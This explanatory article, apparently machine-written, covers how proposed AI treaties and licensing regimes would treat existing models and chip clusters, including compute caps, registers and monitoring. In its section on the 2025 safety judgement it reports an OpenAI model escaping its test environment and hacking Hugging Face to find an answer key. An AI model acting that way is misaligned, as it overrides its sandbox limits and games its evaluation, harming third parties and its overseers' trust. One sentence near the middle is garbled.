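# Grandfathering of existing AI models and computing clusters under new licensing regimes

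## What it means to exempt AI systems that already exist

Grandfathering means exempting things that existed before a rule took effect from some or all of its requirements. A zoning board grandfathers an old shop when it lets the shop stay on a street since reserved for houses. An environmental agency grandfathers existing power plants when it applies a new emissions standard only to new plants. The word comes from the American South, where several states introduced literacy tests and poll taxes for voters between 1890 and 1908 but exempted men whose ancestors could vote before the Civil War. This kept Black citizens from the polls while letting poor whites vote. The US Supreme Court struck down those exemptions in 1915.

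Researchers have proposed treaties and laws that would license, cap or forbid the training of very powerful AI models. The strictest, such as the draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. No such treaty is in force. By the time one took effect, companies would have finished many powerful models and filled data centres with chips that can train more, so the drafters have to decide how the treaty would treat those existing models and chips.

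### Training, weights and tiers

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights: a developer shows the model enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad general knowledge. Post-training usually needs less computing. In this stage, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards it for good answers. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference.

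Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model. Many leading developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

Regulators mostly measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips performed. FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip can perform each second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a week would take about 5,300 of these chips running at full speed.

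A tiered regime sorts models by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or by tests of what they can do, and attaches heavier duties to each higher tier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has three tiers. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring, and above 10^24 nobody may train at all. The European Union's AI Act is much milder. A developer that passes 10^25 FLOP may go ahead, but must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, secure it and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

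### Why the starting date makes trouble

A cap on training governs what developers add. The models they have already finished stay where they are, and so do the chips.

The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is a hundred times the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Even two fairly modest open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, exceed the cap, at roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If a treaty with that cap exempted existing models, it would exempt the entire frontier, and the cap would apply only to new models, including successors to the exempt ones.

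Whether exempting existing models matters depends on what those models can do. Scher and colleagues, writing in November 2025, admit that the design of their agreement depends on it starting before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If somebody has already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, they write, governments must control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures than their draft contains. The assumption that no such system exists gets weaker with every stronger model that a developer finishes before a treaty begins.

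### One model, four treatments

Heron is an imaginary model that its owner trained early in the year on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 has a top speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and policy papers often measure hardware in multiples of that capacity, called "H100-equivalents". If the chips ran at half their top speed on average, ten weeks of training used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. On 1 July, a treaty takes effect with a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

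Under a *full exemption*, Heron's owner can keep selling access, train the model further and copy the weights to a partner's data centre, and has no obligations to the regulator. The cap applies only to Heron's successor. Even a full exemption needs a rule on substantial modification, the point at which a changed system counts as new, because somebody will eventually ask whether Heron is still the exempt model after two years of further training.

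*Retroactive licensing* would require the owner to apply for a licence for a model that it trained lawfully before any licence existed. The regulator can test Heron, which it cannot do with a planned model. Heim and Koessler favour training compute as a first filter partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but they call it a very crude proxy for risk and want capability tests to determine which precautions a model needs. With a finished model, the regulator can skip that filter and start with the tests. It is harder to decide whether Heron may run while the application is pending and what happens if the regulator refuses it. Any application could lead to withdrawal if the regulator has the power to refuse, but without that power the licence amounts to registration.

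A *deployment-only permit* lets the owner run Heron but not train it further. Customers would notice little difference on 1 July, but they might notice a good deal a year later, since Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. The permit prohibits post-training, but unless the drafters also restrict computing at the time of use, the owner can still spend more of it on each question without changing Heron's weights.

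Under *forced withdrawal*, the owner shuts Heron down and either deletes the weights or hands them to a custodian. This is the only treatment that removes a danger in the model itself, and the most expensive. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that at least 700 million people use such systems every week.

All of this assumes that the owner kept the weights to itself. If it had published them in April, the choice would be much narrower. A licence or a withdrawal order would still bind companies that offer Heron as a service, but because it would have little effect on copies on private machines, any treatment of a published model short of full exemption mainly affects people who intend to comply.

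### Models, chips and future shares

Heron's owner also has 10,000 chips, which are available for other work on 2 July. At the same half speed, they would reach the 10^24 cap in just over two days. Exempting the model and exempting the cluster are therefore separate decisions, and a regime can make either exemption alone.

Rules have already treated models and computing clusters separately. Heim and Koessler note that the revoked US order required reports on large computing clusters as well as on models. The cluster requirement depended on operations per second, so it applied to anyone who had enough hardware, however they used it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes controlling hardware, by restricting access to large clusters or regulating their configuration. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, people could keep using existing models, but existing chips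 could stay in service only under monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Exempting models and exempting clusters are legally separate decisions, but they are linked in practice because a widely used model needs a great many chips. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that inference for hundreds of millions of users can exceed training by several orders of magnitude. A government that lets the public keep using Heron has to leave a large fleet of chips running, and many of those chips could train a forbidden model instead. This shortens the breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the limits would need to train such a model. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild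 if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal still leaves the chips in place and relies on monitoring and enforcement.

An owner can also ask for a share of whatever training the regime still allows. Suppose the treaty permits a fixed amount of licensed training each year and divides it according to past use. If Heron's owner did a twentieth of the world's training before July, it would receive a twentieth of the permits. A government could grant the share and still order Heron's deletion, or refuse the share and let the owner keep Heron. The share may well be the owner's most valuable claim, because Heron will be out of date in a few years and the chips will wear out, but a share of permits lasts until someone changes the formula.

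### How long an exemption lasts

Legal scholars treat grandfathering as one of several ways to handle a change of rules. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) describes a range from compensating those who lose from the change, through grandfathering and delayed or partial application, to immediate and even retroactive application.

A permanent exemption has no end date. Under a grace period, the new rule applies to everyone, but existing owners get months or years to comply. Under an expiring exemption, the owner has no obligations under the rule until a fixed date or an event, such as a substantial modification or the retirement of a chip, after which the system counts as new.

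A grace period suits some duties much better than others. Heron's owner could use six months to improve its security, run safety tests or set up incident reporting. But no amount of time would bring Heron under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because nobody can undo the training, so a grace period only postpones the withdrawal of a model above the cap.

Open-ended exemptions have worked poorly in at least one field, American air pollution law, which exempted old power plants from standards that new ones had to meet. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) generally defends grandfathering but criticises this exemption for lasting so long and for letting owners maintain and substantially modify dirty plants without losing it. An AI model is easier to modify than a power plant, so the same mistake would probably do more harm.

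### Reliance, feasibility and agreement

Shavell makes the economic case for exemption with the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the rules then required. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available, and a new factory should install it. The old factory would have to pay for the new scrubber and the refitting, while society would gain only the new device's improvement over the old one, which may not be worth the cost. The argument also extends to parties who acted when there was no rule, which is roughly Heron's position.

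Shavell's argument carries over to AI only in part. Deleting Heron's weights would not recover the money its owner spent on training, but it would prevent all the harm Heron would have done by running, which is a substantial gain if Heron is dangerous. Shavell also limits the argument to durable investments. He sees no reason for past behaviour to count when a precaution consists of continuing effort, such as inspecting a tank for leaks. Guarding weights and reporting incidents look like efforts of that kind, so on his reasoning the owner of an exempt model should start doing them immediately, like everyone else.

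The more familiar argument is that the owner invested under the old law and should be able to rely on it. Kaplow finds this circular, because investors know that laws often change, and their expectation that a law would stay the same deserves protection only if somebody has already decided to protect it. AI developers have a weak claim to surprise, since compute thresholds have been public since the US order of October 2023.

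Feasibility seems to me-too few drafters a minor point, yet it may be the strongest one.

 

The difficulty of enforcement may be a better reason than reliance to exempt existing models. A training run above the cap needs thousands of chips for days or weeks, so inspectors have some chance of noticing it. A finished model is a file, so an inspector who watches the owner delete one copy cannot know that it was the last, and a rule that nobody can check gives the other parties little reassurance.

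Another reason to exempt existing systems is to get countries to sign. Scher and colleagues consider the United States and China indispensable to any agreement, and these two countries would also lose the most if it took away existing models and chips. Scher and colleagues describe their own leniency as a balance between political viability and effectiveness.

Critics can object to exemption on two grounds. First, it rewards racing, because a developer who expects an exemption for whatever it finishes by the cut-off date has a reason to finish more before then, and afterwards it owns something that its slower rivals are not allowed to build. Second, it defeats the cap, because exempt models keep improving and exempt chips can do more each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold annually. At that rate,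 a cluster that never grew could do in two years what takes nine such clusters today. For this reason, their draft restricts research into training methods as well as training itself.

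## What published treaty drafts say about existing models

A cap on training does not affect models that have already been trained, while a ban on use or possession outlaws some of them as soon as it takes effect. Treaty drafters have used both, sometimes in the same document, and few have explained what they want to happen to existing models.

### A ban on possession and use

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) has the strictest wording. It would require every state to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between that threshold and a lower Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits.

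The ban doesn't exempt models trained earlier or set a schedule for deleting them. Read literally, it covers a student who downloaded a large open-weight model last year as well as the company that trained it. Miotti expects dangerous systems to need less computing as algorithms improve, so he has the parties review the thresholds every year and expects reductions. Each reduction would ban some models that had been lawful to own.

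Miotti may not have intended all this. His abstract describes the main provision as a ban on developing systems above the threshold, and his summary of the article also mentions only development. The operative text would presumably take precedence in a dispute, but a government that wanted an exemption could cite the summary.

Miotti leaves another gap by defining FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do much of their training at 16 or even 8 bits, so a lawyer could argue that a model trained mostly at low precision never reached the threshold. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total of operations, whichever is higher.

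### A ban on new training only

Scher and colleagues use the same figure of 10^24 FLOP but get the opposite result for existing models. Their Article IV prohibits training runs. No provision forbids owning or running a model because its training used too much computing, and the definitions mention models created before the agreement only to cap their further training. Permission to run these models is therefore implied by the structure of the text. Scher and colleagues confirm it in their commentary, where they see legitimate reasons to keep using chips for existing services, such as the current versions of ChatGPT.

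The permission has conditions. Large clusters must run under monitoring, and the owner must switch off the chips if inspectors cannot tell whether they are doing forbidden work. No party may deploy a superintelligence, regardless of when it was trained. The agreement defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But small operators would escape supervision, because the agreement leaves up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion weights, at one byte per weight.

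DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the agreement, anyone could keep running it, but nobody could train a new model with even half that compute. Scher and colleagues have a reasonable defence of this apparently arbitrary difference. Like Heim and Koessler, they treat training compute as a stand-in for capability tests, which nobody can run on a model before it exists. A new model would also benefit from newer algorithms, so 10^24 FLOP used after the agreement could produce considerably more capability than the same amount used in 2025. Scher and colleagues set their cap slightly below the best models of August 2025 partly to leave a margin for this.

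They also think that withdrawal would fail. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. They judge that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using published weights, although governments could stop large modifications. This is a good argument for exempting open-weight models but not closed ones, because customers would notice at once if a company kept selling access to a withdrawn model.

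The case for grandfathering closed models rests on safety and on what inspectors can check. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. If that is right, inspectors only have to make sure that nobody trains a new model. This is easier than monitoring how people use finished models, because training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can allow inference while preventing most training. Some companies already monitor use, for example to catch people who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how complete or reliable that monitoring is.

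Leniency also gives countries a reason to join. A member could keep using its chips and models under supervision, while non-members could not buy new chips. The paper adds that members could also cut outsiders off from renting chips or using models over the internet.

Scher and colleagues cite two treaties to show that states sometimes accept limits below what they already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships that its parties had to scrap, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. These precedents fit the low cap better than the exemption, because both treaties reduced the existing stock. The AI agreement is a weaker measure because it would leave the existing stock in place and stop additions.

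### Limits on deployment with no rule for older models

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the essay *Keep the Future Human* in 2025. The essay's appendixes sort models into five tiers by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in none of these has no special duties. Duties grow with each strength, and a system strong in all three needs approval of a safety plan before training and a safety case before deployment. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below a set level. For this tier, it must also cover controllability, alignment with human values and a kill switch that nobody can remove.

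The top tier contains models that exceed 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in inference. Aguirre's proposal would prohibit training or deploying them until an international agreement lifts the cap. The inference limit is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s, and Aguirre approximates a model's rate by the total speed of the cluster that runs it. A model trained well below 10^27 FLOP could therefore exceed the inference limit because its owner ran it on a large enough cluster.

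The deployment ban has no exception for older models. But in Aguirre's example of how a government might introduce the caps, the first step is narrower. The US government would tell companies to stop any *new* training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. This pause would not affect a model finished the week before at 2 × 10^27 FLOP, yet the tier table forbids that model's deployment. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the pause as an emergency measure and the tiers as the permanent rules, which would give the company a grace period until the permanent rules took effect. Another is to read the tiers as applying only to models trained under them. Aguirre does not choose between these readings. The same problem would arise if the international agency he proposes lowered the cap, as he allows it to do when algorithms improve.

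His liability rules would affect existing models whichever reading is right, because they cover operating a system as well as creating it. Someone who runs a highly general, capable and autonomous AI would be liable for all the harm it does, even without negligence. One of several safe harbours covers models below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which puts the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training or less. DeepSeek-V3 would easily qualify. Many of the largest recent models would need another safe harbour, such as proof that the system is controllable.

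*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, which also published *A Narrow Path*, proposes national regulators instead of a cap. It describes three licences. A developer needs a training licence if it is "aiming to train" a model above 10^25 FLOP. A data centre needs a compute licence if its capacity is above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. A developer building on a licensed model needs an application licence, which is granted automatically if what they build does not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

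None of the licences fits a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP before the regulator existed. Its developer has already trained it, so the training licence does not apply. Anyone who wants to build on an existing model has to start from a licensed one, and this model has no licence. The regulator could fix this by issuing licences for past training or by treating old models as licensed, but the brief provides for neither.

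Older models could still be forced out of use by the brief's prohibitions, which apply below the compute thresholds too. ControlAI would forbid developing or deploying an AI that has no safety case, and it would ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. If a developer breaks these rules, the regulator may revoke its licences and delete its systems, and a separate safety board could order a model to be shut down. Requiring a safety case for an existing model would work much like retroactive licensing.

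The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, was more direct. It drafted a model bill with several tiers of regulation and said it did not aim to recall released models. That assurance helps the owner of a published or commercially available model, but its value is less clear for a company that still uses a finished, powerful model only internally.

### A pause that freezes training and keeps services running

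*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario with policy recommendations by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and then the whole world pauses all new training runs, probably by verifying that chips run only inference.

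Because the check separates training from inference, existing models would presumably keep serving customers during the pause. Kokotajlo's remarks in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* support this reading. He wants engineers to develop kits that restrict existing hardware to inference, and he wants data centres that serve customers to keep their work private while research clusters publish theirs. Under Plan A, if the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy only the data centres built after it began, with the aim of preserving the existing stock and returning to the situation before the deal.

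Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains its next stage in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies resume training in monitored data centres under a ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments raise together. Such a ceiling could in principle apply to old models as easily as to new ones, which a limit on training compute cannot sensibly do, but someone has to decide which models exceed it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for this. In the scenario's example, a dispute over a new training method goes to the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until one gives way. If Beijing thought an American model already in service was too dangerous, it would have to rely on the same kind of bargaining. A Plan A co-author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure.

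Plan A is stricter about weights. It advises against publishing those of frontier models, because a covert project could use them to speed up its research and anyone can remove a published model's safeguards. The critique describes this as a ban on further advanced open-weight models, which leaves earlier releases in circulation. The same author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban.

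### Two models under each draft

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient test case because its training compute is public and falls between the caps. The closed frontier example is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in 2026. Training figures for closed models are often missing or uncertain, so the table assumes only that Fable used more than 10^26 FLOP, which the largest runs had probably passed in 2025. That assumption is enough to determine the outcome under every draft except Aguirre's, where the outcome depends on whether the total is above 10^27.

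The table also assumes that both models are in service before each regime begins. "Inferred" marks an outcome that the drafters did not state but that follows from what they left out or from rules they wrote for another purpose.

| Draft | Main compute limit | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP) | Claude Fable 5.2 (assumed above 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal to possess, transfer or use; the text has no exemption | Same |
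| Scher and colleagues | Ban on new training above 10^24 FLOP | May keep running | May keep running on monitored chips |
| Keep the Future Human | Ban on training and deployment above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | May keep running, possibly with a safety case (inferred) | Below both limits: may run with a safety case (inferred). Above either: deployment banned by the tiers, though the pause covers only new runs |
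| ControlAI | Training licence above 10^25 FLOP | No training licence; needs a safety case (inferred) | No licence fits past training; needs a safety case, and the regulator could shut it down (inferred) |
| Plan A | Pause on all new training, then a rising ceiling on capabilities | Keeps running during the pause (inferred) | Same (inferred) |
| Center for AI Policy | Tiered US regulation | No recall intended | No recall intended |

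Only Miotti's treaty clearly takes both models out of service. The two drafts with the lowest cap treat DeepSeek-V3 in opposite ways. How existing models would fare depends more on which actions a draft prohibits than on where it sets the cap.

The inferred entries are less secure than the others. A negotiator could reverse any of them with one sentence, and a regulator might do so on its own initiative by requiring a safety case that no current model can satisfy. For Fable, a requirement to guarantee alignment with human values could be as severe as a ban.

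### Why the drafters chose differently

Whether a draft addresses existing models depends partly on how its cap compared with the models of the time. When Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP in 2025, probably no existing model exceeded that cap, so he had little reason to write a rule for one. Scher and colleagues set their cap below dozens of existing models, so they had to address them. Miotti's cap was equally low, but he wrote no rule for existing models. He may have wanted them gone, or he may have been thinking mainly about the next generation.

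The drafts also differ in the dangers they address. Miotti's preamble names both AI systems that escape control and people who misuse AI. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told Congress in 2023 that he expected systems that enable biological weapons within two to three years. If the concern is misuse, an existing model is dangerous whenever the wrong person runs it, and a ban that covered only new training would not reduce that danger.

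Scher and colleagues mainly fear superintelligence, which nobody had built when they wrote. A model well short of that is a nuisance at worst, unless it helps somebody build a stronger one. They can therefore let the public keep existing models and focus on preventing stronger ones. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, which is much easier to ask of people who can keep the tools they already use.

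The AI Futures Project shares much of that fear but doubts that a complete halt would last. It thinks a treaty would probably collapse after some years and the world would start racing again, so it wants to use the time to build better models under supervision and have those models work on safety. Nate Soares, who works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues, disagrees. In remarks collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he argues that people working with AIs on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended) will probably converge on wrong answers and continue when they should stop.

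This disagreement is about future models, and the two sides are close on existing ones. Plan A also outlines a stricter alternative, Plan S, nicknamed "Shut It All Down". The first step in its preferred version of Plan S is to stop making frontier AIs more capable. Even this plan would leave current services alone, or at least would not begin by removing them.

The benefits of existing models make this position easier to defend. Kokotajlo expects that AI frozen at its July 2026 level would still transform society over twenty years about as much as the internet did. If he is right, a treaty that kept existing models in use would preserve much of AI's value, and governments would need a strong reason to give it up.

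### Whether the 2025 judgement still holds

The August 2025 safety argument by Scher and colleagues assumes that no existing model could cause a catastrophe merely by running. It also depends on no existing model being able to substantially automate AI development. Such a model could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for limits on hardware.

Events in 2026 have weakened the judgement on both counts. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in late July, Kokotajlo discusses an incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment. It then hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key that would improve its test score. The harm was far from catastrophic, but it came from running an already trained model, so a cap on new training would not have prevented it.

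On the second condition, Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everybody else's. The research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft cover this, since a company can't avoid them by giving the research to a model. But compliance would be hard to check, because inspectors would have to watch what existing models do. Scher and colleagues could treat this gap as tolerable in 2025 because the models were not good enough at the research for it to matter much.

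Others regard current models as manageable. Alexander describes today's AIs as slightly misaligned but easy enough to get useful work out of. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants to ban the creation of all new models but would let people keep running those that have "already seen widespread deployment", since they probably will not contribute to a loss of human control. A forum comment is weak evidence, but the distinction is useful because after millions of people have used a model for a year, its owner and everyone else have learned something about how it behaves. Nobody has comparable evidence about a model that finished training last week, or one that a company runs only for its own researchers.

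The judgement therefore seems sound for DeepSeek-V3 and most of the other 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted, but it is much harder to defend for the leading models of late 2026. Their draft agreement separates old models from new ones only by whether they were created before it entered into force. If governments adopted it in 2027, they would be relying on a judgement about the models of 2025 to exempt every model finished by then.

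Plan A has the same weakness over a longer period. In its scenario, the United States and China reach their deal around 2029, so the models that kept running through the pause would be those of 2029. Plan A calls for models released to the public afterwards to be bad at AI research, which suggests an awareness of the danger. A pause enforced by checking for inference would not remove that skill from models already in service.

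A drafter could fix the exemption by making it depend on evidence about each model. The treaty could list the models that may stay in use, after tests of whether they can carry out AI research or serious cyberattacks, much as the Washington Naval Treaty listed the ships to be disposed of. Older open-weight models would go on the list largely because nobody can recall them. If a frontier model were found to have either capability, its owner would have to stop running it or apply the controls on inference that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft.

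## Finding and registering existing AI chips

Inspectors cannot tell whether a chip is running an old model or training a new one unless they know where the chip is. A treaty that lets people keep using existing models therefore needs a baseline declaration, the first chip inventory that each government files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that tracking chips is crucial because AI development depends on them.

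Arms-control treaties have often begun with the parties declaring the weapons they already had. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty listed their capital ships with tonnages, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under START. Scher and colleagues apply this approach to chips in Article V of their draft and in an appendix on locating chips.

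### What the register contains

Article V covers any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. The chips don't have to be working together. For example, the article covers three ordinary eight-H100 servers if they are in the same building.

Governments have 120 days from the treaty's start to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. Each entry lists the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Knowing the connections helps inspectors judge whether a cluster could do large-scale training. Governments must update the register at least every 90 days.

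Anyone who wants to move registered chips, even within one country, must give the treaty's technical agency 14 days' notice and get its approval. The agency may send inspectors to watch the move. A broken chip stays on the register as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction, and nobody may sell its parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could write off chips as scrap, repair them and use them somewhere else.

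Owners would keep their chips. Heron's 10,000 chips would stay in their data centre, with cameras and inspectors added. Somebody with 200 chips would probably have to move them into a larger monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage this by subsidising electricity or buying the chips.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would similarly require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and accept inspections. Customers would also need permission to resell chips. Phones and laptops would be exempt because, by Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all those in the world.

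### Why the line is at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working out how long a small cluster would take to reach their training limits. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. They also assume that the chips achieve half of that on average, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then manage:

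16 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, the two limits take:

- 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins: about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins: about 63 million seconds, or two years

The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore train a model in the monitored range in a week, but would have to run the cluster continuously for two years to train a forbidden one. Few people would reach the threshold of 16 H100s by accident, because the chips are expensive.

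A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that authorities can easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They leave open the possibility of lowering the threshold to eight later.

The two-year figure applies only to new models. For existing models, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP, which 16 chips would reach in 73 days. Someone could therefore download an open-weight model and exceed that limit within three months on chips that never had to be registered. The registration threshold also works only if algorithms don't improve. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, 6 chips could do after one year what takes 16 today, and 2 chips would be enough after two years.

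Owners could also try to stay below the threshold by dividing a large cluster. Article V forbids this, along with connecting small sets of chips or moving them between sites to avoid monitoring. For loose chips, it calls only for governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales.

### The order of the search

The appendix has a staged timetable that starts with the largest clusters. The times below use the same assumptions as before, so Heron's 10,000 chips now need 28 hours to reach the cap instead of the two days they needed at 16-bit precision.

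| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly follow the training times, so authorities should reach a cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. This works for a cluster of exactly 100 chips, but a cluster of 99 falls into the last group and could complete six such runs before its deadline.

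The timetable also conflicts with Article V, which requires every cluster above 16 to be on the register within 120 days. Two years is probably a more realistic estimate of how long the police would need to find the small ones. A negotiator could keep 120 days as the deadline for owners to report their clusters and allow authorities two years to find the owners who didn't.

Most of the world's AI computing capacity should be found in the first days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. All five are American and have large, well-known data centres. The delays would affect the remaining 29%, especially chips whose owners don't want to report them.

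### Checking what owners declare

Scher and colleagues do not expect voluntary declarations to satisfy anyone, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They propose several independent checks, which work best for clusters of different sizes.

Sales records are the most useful check overall. Nvidia and other chip makers know whom they sold to, and so do server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Domestic authorities would get complete records for the past few years and compare them with the declarations, while foreign inspectors might see only samples. Even a secret government project has probably bought chips from a supplier that keeps records. But records of the first sale don't show where a chip went after a smuggler bought it.

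*Power use* reveals large sites. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. Inspectors could visit any site that uses an unusually large amount of electricity, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants. But sixteen chips use about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building.

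Power figures are also a rough way to count chips. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from this and other evidence that the company used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Hundreds of thousands of chips could therefore go undeclared even if the electricity figure were correct.

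*Satellite images* show buildings, substations and waste heat. They work for sites with more than about 10,000 chips and don't require the observed country's permission, but they can't show how many chips are inside. *Inspections* can determine the number, since a data centre is unmistakable from the inside, but inspectors need a reason to visit a particular building.

The smallest clusters leave few physical signs, so authorities would depend more on people. They could interview technicians, monitor the black market and offer to buy chips. *Article X*, from a web version of If Anyone Builds It's treaty, would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report concealed chips, undeclared data centres or falsified declarations. A large secret project needs many staff, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking other countries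 but only somewhat useful for domestic searches.

Software updates could make chips report their location, but Scher and colleagues give this a minor role. They doubt that current chips would withstand tampering by a government, and owners can decline to update.

### How many chips exist

Inspectors can judge a declaration more easily if they know roughly what the total should be. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running and the other 4 to 8 million were waiting for installation. A register that listed only working data centres would miss the uninstalled chips. Article V avoids this by covering any set of chips above the threshold.

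Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year. At that rate, the total of 20 million at the end of 2025 would grow to about 52 million by the end of 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch found in July that more than 60 very large sites hold the equivalent of 12 million H100s, or 27% of deployed capacity. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives a total of 44 million, which is probably too high for July because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. Fifty million is a reasonable round figure for the end of 2026.

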